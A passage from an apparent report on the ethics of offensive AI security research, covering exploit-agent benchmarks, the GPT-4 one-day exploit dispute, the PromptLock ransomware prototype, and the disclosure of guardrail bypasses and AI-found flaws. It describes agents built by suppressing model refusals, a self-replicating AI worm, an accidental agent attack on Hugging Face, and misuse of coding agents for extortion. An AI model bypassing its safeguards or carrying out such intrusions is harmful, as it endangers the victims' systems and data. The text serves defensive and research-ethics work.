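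The 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts were less likely to recognise dual use (44%) than the 27 that released either (70%). Some authors may have kept their code private for commercial reasons or because it was untidy. Happe and Cito were therefore right not to count unexplained withholding as a safety measure in their main figure.

Of the 49 papers (91%) that describe protecting the experiment, 31 describe only one measure, and the audit accepted a limit on targets written into the agent's prompt as a measure. Anthropic's incidents show that such a limit may achieve little when the network is open. In four of the nine papers that may have needed an ethics review, the agent attacked a dedicated practice system over the public internet. Happe and Cito included these four among the nine because an accident could have affected someone else.

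The audit records only what the papers report, and their authors may have done more. A team may have told a model provider about a bypass in a private email, or consulted an ethics board and left that out for lack of space. Happe and Cito therefore call a missing statement a gap in reporting and make no accusation. Most of the papers also appeared before the 2026 conference rules, so their authors broke no rule by leaving these matters out. Happe and Cito themselves wrote one of the two early papers from which they traced later work, and they note that the practice of suppressing a model's refusals goes back to both.

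## What a proof of concept proves

Researchers usually justify an offensive prototype by what defenders will learn from it, so a reviewer needs to know what a working prototype would show. People may take a single demonstration to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that an attack is possible, that it works reliably, that it works against real systems with active defences, and that criminals will use it.

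### Four claims and their evidence

One genuine success can show that an attack is possible. Researchers have to report what help the agent had and check that it succeeded in the way they describe. An agent that finds a published attack and runs it has shown less than one that devises its own, even if both take control of the same machine.

Showing that a system is reliable requires running it repeatedly and reporting how often it succeeds. Many published scores count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. In the safety report for its 2026 model GPT-5.5, OpenAI counted a simulated attack as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials, and the model passed 14 of 15 scenarios. An agent with a one-in-ten chance on each trial would pass such a scenario about four times in five. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.5 on 11 longer attack scenarios, and it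 solved 7, but with an average success rate of 26%.

A low success rate matters more for some attacks than for others. A criminal who attacks thousands of neglected machines can fail on most of them and still profit, but one failed attempt inside a well-guarded network may alert the defenders.

To show that an attack works against defended systems, researchers need to test it against defences, such as intrusion-detection software and staff who respond to alarms. The UK's AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI judged that this might indicate an ability to attack small companies with weak security, once the attacker was inside the network. It also noted that the simulation lacked defensive tools that many real networks have. In Irregular's tests, the model's average success rate was 98% on simulated network attacks but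 54% on evasion.

No laboratory test can show that criminals will use an attack. Their decision depends on their skills, whether they have easier ways to make money, and how likely they think they are to get caught. The best evidence comes from investigations of real attacks, though an experiment can help by measuring what an attack would cost.

The Toronto worm study gives good evidence for the first claim and some for the second. The worm spread through most of its test network in repeated runs, but every machine had a known weakness and none had active defences. Planting the weaknesses made sense because the researchers then knew what the agent could have found on each machine, which made its failures informative too. But it also means the share of machines the worm captured can't be used to estimate the share it would capture in a real company's network.

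Guan and colleagues conclude that a self-replicating AI adversary is "a present capability", which fairly describes what happened in their laboratory. They also suggest that a worm could exploit newly published flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. That prediction needs evidence about real organisations' defences, which the study did not collect.

### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

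A dispute in 2024 shows how hard it can be to establish even that an attack is possible. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied flaws that are public but that some system owners have not yet repaired. They recreated 15 such flaws in open-source software in an isolated environment, then gave an AI agent the public description of each flaw and a set of tools that included web search. Using OpenAI's GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. Nine other models and two standard security scanners exploited none, although several of the flaws were of kinds that the scanners could not test.

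The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited at least once in five tries. Its success rate per try was 40%. These figures describe much the same performance, since an agent with a 40% chance on each try would succeed at least once in five tries about 92% of the time. Without the descriptions, the agent correctly identified a third of the flaws but exploited only one.

Fang and colleagues also estimated that a successful attack cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert's time. They describe the comparison as a rough guide to trends. It is relevant to whether criminals might want to use such an agent, but it leaves out the cost of finding victims and avoiding arrest.

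In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security specialist Chris Rohlf objected that the agent may have looked up the answers. He found public exploits, meaning working attack code or instructions, for 11 of the flaws. The official database entries linked to them, and the agent could search the web. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised them, but the agent could still have looked them up. Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, and it failed. He concluded that the study had shown a useful form of automation but offered no proof that GPT-4 could devise attacks.

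Rohlf's objection does not explain every success. The agent exploited 13 flaws, so at least two successes involved flaws for which he reported no public exploit. His single trial is also weak evidence. An agent that finds and runs somebody else's attack is still a danger to anyone who has not repaired the flaw. But Rohlf was right that the experiment could not separate the two abilities, and the difference matters to defenders. If agents depended on published exploits, defenders could repair the flaws with public exploits first and would have more time for the rest.

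#### Withholding details and checking results

Rohlf could not settle the question because Fang and colleagues had not released their code, the agent's outputs, or their prompts (the written instructions that directed the agent). They had told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and the company asked them not to release the prompts publicly. Fang and colleagues offered the prompts on request and argued that other researchers in AI and security also withhold details for ethical reasons. Rohlf replied that releasing the material would endanger nobody, that secrecy keeps information from defenders, and that people should assume criminals already have similar tools. Neither side measured the risk of release.

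This conflict was partly avoidable. Fang and colleagues could have repeated the test with web search switched off, or reported for each success whether the agent had opened a page containing a working exploit. Either would have addressed Rohlf's main objection without releasing the prompt. Researchers who plan to withhold an agent should therefore identify the most likely mundane explanation for its success and run an experiment that could rule it out. They can also let vetted outsiders examine the agent to check the result.

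For each detail they removed from the worm paper, Guan and colleagues considered whether other researchers could still understand the threat without it. They also plan to publish the test network, which would let outsiders judge how difficult it was and try their own agents on it, though they still could not confirm what the worm did.

#### What later tests found

In 2025 Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues at the same laboratory, including Fang, released a larger and more open test, *CVE-Bench*. They collected 40 flaws in web applications, all with the highest severity rating, and published their data and code. They wrote that the earlier work had covered too few tasks and types of attack to simulate real conditions well. For each flaw they built a working attack, to prove that the task was possible, and an automatic grader. Setting up each flaw took 5 to 24 person-hours.

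The agents scored far below the 87% reported in 2024. Zhu and colleagues' abstract gives a best result of 13%, while their results section gives 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original best scores as 10% and 12.5%. These results do not refute the 2024 study, because the flaws and scoring were different, but they suggest that its 15 flaws were a poor guide to how agents would do on others.

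Openness also let later reviewers find faults in the benchmark's original scoring, which new versions corrected. *CyberEvolver* also lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks in the first version. The omitted tasks and the scoring faults prevent an exact comparison, but they hardly account for a rise from 13% to 90%.

Current models can do what Rohlf doubted GPT-4 could do. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built eight working exploits on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser with strong defences and combined them into a complete attack. These results do not show that the 2024 study was sound, because a claim can be true even if the experiment that first supported it left another explanation open.

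Rohlf's question about what a model works out and what it retrieves also remains relevant. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. The benchmark supplies the fixes and debugging tools and allows five attempts per flaw, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also worried that the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra scored 39%, according to the consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

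Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none in the most difficult group. A defender can learn more about the danger to real products from these results than from a perfect score on old flaws. However, finding a flaw in a product is easier than using it undetected against a company that is watching for attacks.

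### How a university prototype became PromptLock

A prototype can also distort the evidence about what criminals are doing. On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET had found the program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its attack code while it ran.

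PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). The researchers had not clearly marked its academic origin, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, it took ESET two days to learn that PromptLock was academic work. ESET published its correction on 3 September.

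Later accounts somewhat exaggerate ESET's mistake. NYU Tandon wrote in *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* that analysts had mistaken the prototype for real malware, and iTnews reported that ESET had judged it functional and the work of criminals. But ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept in its first announcement, and had also reported that nobody had seen it in an actual attack. ESET did not know who had made it. That still mattered, because a criminal's unfinished program suggests that an attack may be coming, whereas a university's mainly shows that one is possible.

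The NYU researchers wrote that their prototype had never been deployed outside controlled test environments and that they had released no usable samples. The university maintains that the program does not work outside the laboratory, so both statements may be literally true. But ESET listed seven sample files, identified the model the program used, and described the instructions in its built-in prompts. The researchers had withheld scripts and other material from the public for fear of helping attackers, yet sending the program to a public scanning service disclosed part of its design. A reviewer should treat such an upload as a release and ask for a plan before it happens.

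Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it led people to discuss defences early. No major antivirus product had detected the program, which was worth knowing. But he also said the coverage spread widely because the program was presented as "in the wild", meaning in use outside the laboratory. Some of the attention therefore came from a false belief about the threat, and defenders who acted on that belief may have neglected more pressing problems.

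Mistaking a prototype for a real attack can also lead to circular reasoning. If a database had counted PromptLock as a criminal attack, researchers could have cited their own field's prototype as proof that such prototypes were needed. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, avoids this by identifying the program as research that caused no actual harm. The monitor classed it as a hazard, not an incident.

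Researchers could reduce the confusion by putting their institution's name and a contact address inside the program, and by telling antivirus companies before uploading the program. If a visible label might affect the test, they could send the file to the companies directly. Criminals could copy a label to make their own software look harmless, so analysts would need to confirm it with the institution and should still study the file as they would any other.

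### The necessity test

The necessity test asks researchers to build only what their question requires, and to prefer a weaker demonstration if it would settle the matter. The argument for it has four premises:

1. An offensive prototype can cause harm, and a more capable one can usually cause more.
2. Researchers should not impose a risk on others if they can get the same benefit with less risk.
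3. The benefit of a demonstration is its answer to a particular question.
4. A weaker demonstration sometimes answers that question equally well.

Researchers should therefore choose the weaker demonstration in such cases, and should always leave out abilities that do not help answer the question.

The first premise is about the ability to do harm, so a "weaker" prototype need not be less finished. The Toronto team added a check to keep the worm from starting outside the laboratory, which made the program more elaborate but safer. Rohlf might reply that criminals already have similar tools, so a more capable prototype adds little risk. If he is right, the test matters much less, but researchers would have to show that his argument holds for the particular ability they want to add.

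The second premise follows from the Menlo principle of beneficence. The third is easier to abuse, because a team can choose a question that only a very dangerous prototype can answer, such as whether a hidden, fully autonomous worm can take over a company. A reviewer should therefore ask who needs the answer, what they would do differently with it, and which of the four claims they need to know about.

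Whether a weaker demonstration would be enough is a scientific question on which experts can disagree. In the Minnesota case, the IEEE committee thought a simulated software project would have been enough.

Guan and colleagues applied part of the test when they left out concealment, which they considered "not strictly necessary to demonstrate the credibility of the threat". Others had already studied AI agents that break into machines and prompts that copy themselves between email assistants, but it was still unknown whether an agent could both reason about different machines and copy itself, so Guan and colleagues had a reason to build a complete worm.

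Even so, the team could have started with a weaker version, in which the agent broke into a machine and proved it had control, and a researcher then started the next copy by hand. This would have tested whether the attack could spread through a varied network, without the team having to create a program that copied itself. It would not have shown whether the agent could install its own copies, so the team might still have needed the full worm. But a reviewer could have approved the weaker version first and made the next stage depend on its results.

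#### The objection that people dismiss weak demonstrations

Some researchers fear that a modest demonstration will change nobody's mind. Guan and colleagues cite several earlier studies that dismissed small models as too weak to pose a serious threat, and argue that those models mainly lacked the right information and support. A company may also refuse to pay for new defences until someone shows it a complete attack. On this view, a weak demonstration can be worse than a strong one because it carries some risk and achieves nothing.

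The objection has some merit, but the critics in these cases were mostly asking for better experiments. The researchers could have answered Rohlf by running the agent without web search, but not by making it more powerful. Some critics of the Toronto worm said basic monitoring might have detected it. The team could test that by adding ordinary monitoring to the network, which would strengthen the evidence without making the worm more dangerous.

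Sometimes the more dangerous prototype is necessary. For example, researchers cannot learn whether an attacker who tries to hide can defeat good defences by testing a worm that does not try to hide. The benefit would then have to justify the extra risk, and the researchers would need stronger containment.

Persuasion is also a poor guide to how much to build, because someone nearly always remains unconvinced. Even the complete Toronto worm left some experts doubtful. Researchers should aim to convince a reasonable specialist who has examined the evidence, and not keep adding abilities until no sceptics remain.

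### Real attacks as a rival source of evidence

Researchers can now answer some questions by studying criminal attacks, where they once needed prototypes. In August 2025, the month ESET found PromptLock, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health care providers and emergency services. According to CyberScoop, the agent automated the search for weaknesses, collected victims' passwords and helped to break into networks. It also decided which data to steal and how to word the demands. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* likewise contrasted the NYU prototype with the criminals who were already using AI.

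The 2026 cases involve more autonomy. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a July 2026 ransomware operation, as the first documented case that a language model carried out entirely. They mention JadePuffer and the autonomous attack on Thailand's finance ministry only briefly, without describing how well defended the victims were or how much a person had prepared in advance.

Real attacks that used AI agents are better evidence of criminal use than any prototype, and they show that agents can get into at least some real systems. They are poor evidence of how reliably agents succeed, because investigators rarely know how many other attempts failed. They also can't show which defence would have stopped an attack, since nobody can repeat the attack with one defence changed.

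The reports are also selective. Security companies have a commercial interest in reporting frightening attacks, and an AI company mainly sees the misuse of its own services. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the model's developer. The Toronto team therefore could not have learned from the 2025 extortion case whether a small open-weight model could direct a worm.

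The accidental attack on Hugging Face is unusual evidence that an agent can succeed for a time against a defended company capable of catching it. But the attack is not evidence of what criminals intend, and researchers could not ethically set out to repeat it without the company's agreement.

Another prototype that only shows an AI agent breaking into deliberately weak machines would add little now, because the possibility is well established and criminals are already using AI agents. It could also do more harm than a similar prototype could in 2024, because anyone who obtained it could connect it to a much better model than researchers had then.

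Prototypes can still help answer questions that real attacks leave open. Researchers can run the same agent against several defences to find out which works best, or measure how often the agent fails. They can also study attacks that have not yet happened. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used language models to speed up familiar work, and rarely for novel attacks. Defenders may therefore learn more from a prototype of a novel attack than from another prototype of a familiar one, but there is also less evidence that criminals would have developed the novel attack without the researchers' help. A reviewer could ask applicants to name the documented attacks closest to their project and explain which questions those attacks leave unanswered.

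## Disclosure: whom to tell before publishing

Researchers who build an offensive prototype may learn things that other people need to know before the paper appears. Suppose the university team from the earlier hypothetical has finished its tests, and its agent has found a previously unknown flaw in a program on one of the borrowed servers. The team had to get past the language model's refusals to make the agent attack anything, and the finished agent can break into many kinds of server. The program's maker can repair the flaw and the model company can make its refusals harder to get past, but nobody can patch the agent's general ability.

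Security researchers developed coordinated disclosure for flaws in software. It fits guardrail bypasses less well, and general capabilities less well still.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The researcher first sends the vendor, which may be a company or a group of volunteer maintainers, a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Both sides know the publication deadline from the start. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and prepares a patch. If all goes well, the vendor releases the patch before the deadline and users install it before the researcher publishes, but the researcher publishes even if the vendor does nothing.

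Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out one timetable for disclosing flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 4 January 2027. If the maintainers have not replied by 19 January, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. It aims to publish on 3 February, but maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If they release a patch on 20 January, Anthropic would normally hold back the full technical details until 19 February to give users time to install it. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

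The best-known outside coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an emergency response team in the United States that has taken reports since 1988. It helps when a vendor does not answer or when one flaw affects many vendors.

Supporters of full disclosure, the older practice of publishing at once, distrusted private reporting. Happe and colleagues describe practitioners who thought openness was essential to keep defenders aware, while vendors and emergency response teams preferred coordination. A vendor with no deadline can ignore a flaw for years, and in that time criminals may find it while users don't know they need to protect themselves. But immediate publication exposes everyone who cannot act that day. A deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor the first chance to act but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

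AI has strengthened the case for publishing flaws sooner. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a new rule for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Both organisations' main reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to.

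Vendors warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws. They said they might also fix Project Zero's findings before more severe flaws, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

The two organisations disagree about whether to wait before publishing details once a patch is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting longer creates a "false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still waits 30 days. The wait may hinder less capable attackers, but if Silvanovich is right about the capable ones, it mostly keeps details from defenders.

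### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone having time to read the report. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to look for flaws. Anthropic itself also reports flaws in open-source software and tracks these reports in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. Of the other 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

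Anthropic (2026) gives a less bleak figure on its dashboard, counting 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (about 12%) as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, though only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

The trend also depends on how fixes are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 15 more fixes between September and November, against nearly 12,000 new findings. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts Anthropic's broader count at 421 in September, and that count rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Most of the 12,000 findings were candidates that no human had checked. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its figures make the programme look worse than it is. Even so, by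 Anthropic's own count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch.

In May, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to being early in its 90-day window. But by November some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a public report, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days. It had to choose between publishing flaws that volunteers had not fixed and extending its deadline, which would give other vendors less reason to take deadlines seriously.

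Human labour is the main constraint, because someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, judge its severity, and write and test a patch. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL project, said in November that he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had given 51.3% those ratings.

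AI may help with the repairs too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to patch six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack while leaving the program's behavior unchanged. The flaws were chosen to be hard, so models may do better on simpler ones.

According to KIberblick, cURL has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October. The project has in effect returned to full disclosure for these flaws because it lacks the time to handle them privately.

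A university team whose agent found hundreds of flaws would face the same problem with fewer staff. Anthropic tries to agree with maintainers on a manageable pace before sending a large batch of reports. A reviewer could ask a team to agree on a pace before the agent's first run, and to say who will check the findings.

### Guardrail bypasses

As with a software flaw, a particular company can act on a bypass. A vendor can often remove a software flaw by correcting its code, but a model provider may only be able to retrain the model or add a filter, and a variation on the bypass may still work. Someone then has to judge when the provider has done enough for the researchers to publish. A bypass may also work on several companies' models, so a team that tells only one provider and publishes after its fix could expose the other companies' users.

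In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed what reports of bypasses companies accepted in August 2026. Both have a stake in this, since Rich Barton-Cooper has reported bypasses himself and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They found concrete reporting routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies pay for bypasses that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's own grading. They cannot publish without the company's consent, and Anthropic's terms apply even after it has fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether researchers may tell another company whose model has the same weakness.

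Anthropic has a more open, unpaid programme for bypasses that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. The company set this up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ because of outside pressure, not the severity of the danger. They may be right, but a company could reasonably be more secretive about a bypass that helps people build weapons.

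Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left bypasses out of any disclosure programmes they had. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of bypasses based on a few examples, and that researchers can't describe a method through a feedback button. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a bypass that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

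In Happe and Cito's audit, none of the nine papers in which researchers bypassed guardrails reports telling the provider. Poor disclosure channels may partly explain this, but they don't fully excuse it, because a researcher can always try to contact a provider and record the attempt.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a disclosure system for AI flaws in general. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them from legal action. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected by the flaw.

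Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for bypasses. It would vet the people who submit them, grade every bypass on the same scale, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help researchers publish and would release figures on how long each company took to respond. The clearinghouse would need very good security because it would hold a large collection of working bypasses.

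Part of this system has existed since July 2026, when researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

### The "Friendly Fire" brief

Some findings do not fit any company's categories. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, released Friendly Fire, a demonstration that attackers could turn coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against people using them to check software for security problems.

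According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, the finding was outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies. Milanov and Khlaaf contacted them anyway and offered to help verify it. They don't say when they did so and mention no deadline or reply, so readers cannot tell whether the companies had time to act before publication. Milanov and Khlaaf removed the harmful component from the public code and offered the original to AI companies and researchers on request. They also postponed some further experiments to publish sooner, so that people using the agents could protect themselves.

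The AI Now Institute believes that nobody can fix the weakness in the models, and addresses its advice to governments and organisations that use the agents. If that is right, waiting for a patch would have achieved little, and the users needed the warning most. But the companies might still have made the software around the model safer or warned their customers, so a short period of notice would have been useful. Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process after researchers reported a different weakness in its coding agent, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Milanov and Khlaaf were right to contact the companies despite the policies, but they would have set a better example by publishing the dates.

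### Capabilities that nobody can patch

The developer of an open-weight model can make its next release safer but cannot change the copies people already have. The Toronto team had no vendor to tell, so it consulted government bodies before publishing its worm study.

A government can warn hospitals and power companies, and its intelligence agencies may know whether criminals are working on something similar. But the government may also want to use the capability for its own attacks, or prefer that researchers never publish. Researchers should therefore listen to a government's advice but not let the government alone decide when they publish. Computer emergency response teams can often help more, because they already write advisories and send them to many organisations. Companies that make security software can prepare ways to detect the attack if researchers describe the traces it leaves.

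To limit leaks, researchers should send each of these recipients only the material they need. An official deciding whether to issue a warning needs the results and an honest account of the test conditions, but probably not the code. A security company may need records of the agent's activity.

A disclosure deadline gives a vendor time to patch a software flaw, but for a general capability it can only give defenders time to prepare. Researchers might, for example, give an emergency response team 45 days to draft advice and security companies the same 45 days to test their detection tools, then publish whether or not that work is finished. The fixed date is important because some defenders will always be unprepared, such as a clinic with a machine that nobody monitors, and waiting for all of them would delay publication indefinitely.

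How long researchers wait before publishing should depend on what the recipients plan to do in that time and how soon other people are likely to make the same discovery. Project Zero has occasionally made exceptions to its deadlines, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that were very hard to fix. In that case, chip and software makers had specific changes to work on while the flaws were secret. If nobody can say what they would do to prepare during a delay, researchers have little reason to hold back a general warning, though they may still have good reason to leave out the details.

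Silvanovich urges vendors to plan protections other than patches, since attackers may find a flaw first. For example, a vendor might temporarily switch off part of a program. Defenders depend heavily on such measures against a general capability, such as monitoring a network more closely or separating its most important machines. Early notice is most useful when researchers report which of these measures worked in their tests.

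Early notice can also be unfair. Anthropic aims to notify every affected maintainer before it publishes a flaw that recurs across many projects. Nobody could notify every organisation at risk from an agent that can attack almost any of them. Researchers who tell only large security companies give those companies' customers a head start. They can reduce this advantage by also telling public bodies that advise schools, clinics and small firms.

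### Legal exposure

Researchers who fear a lawsuit may keep a finding to themselves or publish it anonymously without telling the vendor. Hacking laws pose little risk to a team that attacks its own machines. The risk is greater when the team tests a product on a company's computers, which it must do to find a bypass in a model the company hosts.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. The policy does not protect someone who looks for a flaw in order to extort the product's owner, even if they call the work research.

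The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and a state or foreign prosecutor can still bring charges. It also covers only security flaws. A bypass that helps someone break into computers probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a bypass that produces racist text does.

Copyright law is a separate problem, because Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids getting around technical locks on protected works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, such as when they suspended researchers' accounts. An exemption would not have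 prevented those suspensions. An existing exemption for good-faith security research remained in force. The government reviews these exemptions every three years, with the next decision due in 2027.

A company's terms can be as much of an obstacle as the law, so some researchers want safe harbours, in which a company promises not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. Many technology companies make this promise for ordinary security research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover bypasses, because companies often exclude them from their security programmes and, in their usage policies, forbid attempts to produce harmful output. Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 is an improvement, but it covers only one kind of misuse. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tries the same bypass on five companies' models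 may need a promise from each.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue them. Their evidence is that OpenAI supported, and later stopped supporting, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. This suggests that companies worry about liability, but not that the worry is why they leave reports unanswered.

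Disclosure across borders can raise export-control questions. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list. According to Happe and colleagues, researchers and major vendors objected between 2015 and 2017 that the controls would obstruct routine work, such as reporting a flaw to someone in another country. The United States declined to apply the text as first written, and the scope was later narrowed to allow harmless security work. The European Union also controls exports of intrusion software. A working offensive agent looks more like a controlled tool than a description of a flaw does, so a team should get legal advice before sending an agent abroad, even to a defender.

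Universities can remove some of these risks before a project starts. If a study depends on bypassing a company's guardrails, the university can ask the company for written permission to run the tests, share the results with other affected companies, and publish by an agreed date. If the company refuses, the team and its reviewers will at least know about the dispute before the study produces a finding.

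## Publishing in full, in part or to vetted readers

After giving their private warnings, researchers have to decide what to make public. The team whose agent broke into twenty borrowed servers could publish its paper with the agent's code, cut the details most useful to attackers, delay publication for some months, give the code only to vetted people, or publish nothing. A team can combine these options, as the Toronto researchers did when they published a redacted paper and planned managed access to the worm's code.

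### What each option gives to whom

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that AI researchers can release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. A skilled attacker can often write the code after reading the paper, so releasing the code mostly helps less skilled attackers. Publication matters most to people who can use the work but could not have produced it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone".

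For an offensive agent, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Option | Defenders | Attackers | Scientists who want to check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Can test their own systems with the agent | Get a working tool that nobody can take back | Can rerun the experiments |
| Redacted paper | Get the warning and general advice | Learn that the attack works, but must rebuild the rest | Can judge the reasoning but not repeat the tests |
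| Delay | Gain time to prepare, if someone warns them privately | Get the same material later | Must wait |
| Managed access | Can test the agent if they pass the vetting | Get the agent only through a leak or a false identity | Can rerun the experiments if they pass the vetting |
| No publication | Get only private warnings | Get nothing unless the work leaks | Can check nothing, and may not know the work exists |

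As a compromise, a team could release a finished program without its readable source code. Happe and colleagues see some sense in this, because malicious users can use source code to find the safeguards and work out how to remove them. But they also say language models can now turn a finished program back into source code, so the protection may not last long.

Researchers can provide managed access by giving vetted people a copy of the agent, or by hosting it themselves and letting vetted people run it there. Hosting lets researchers log use and cut it off, and avoids the risk that a recipient will leak a copy. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives this kind of oversight as one reason for managed access, and proposes stricter checks for riskier tools.

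### Information hazards

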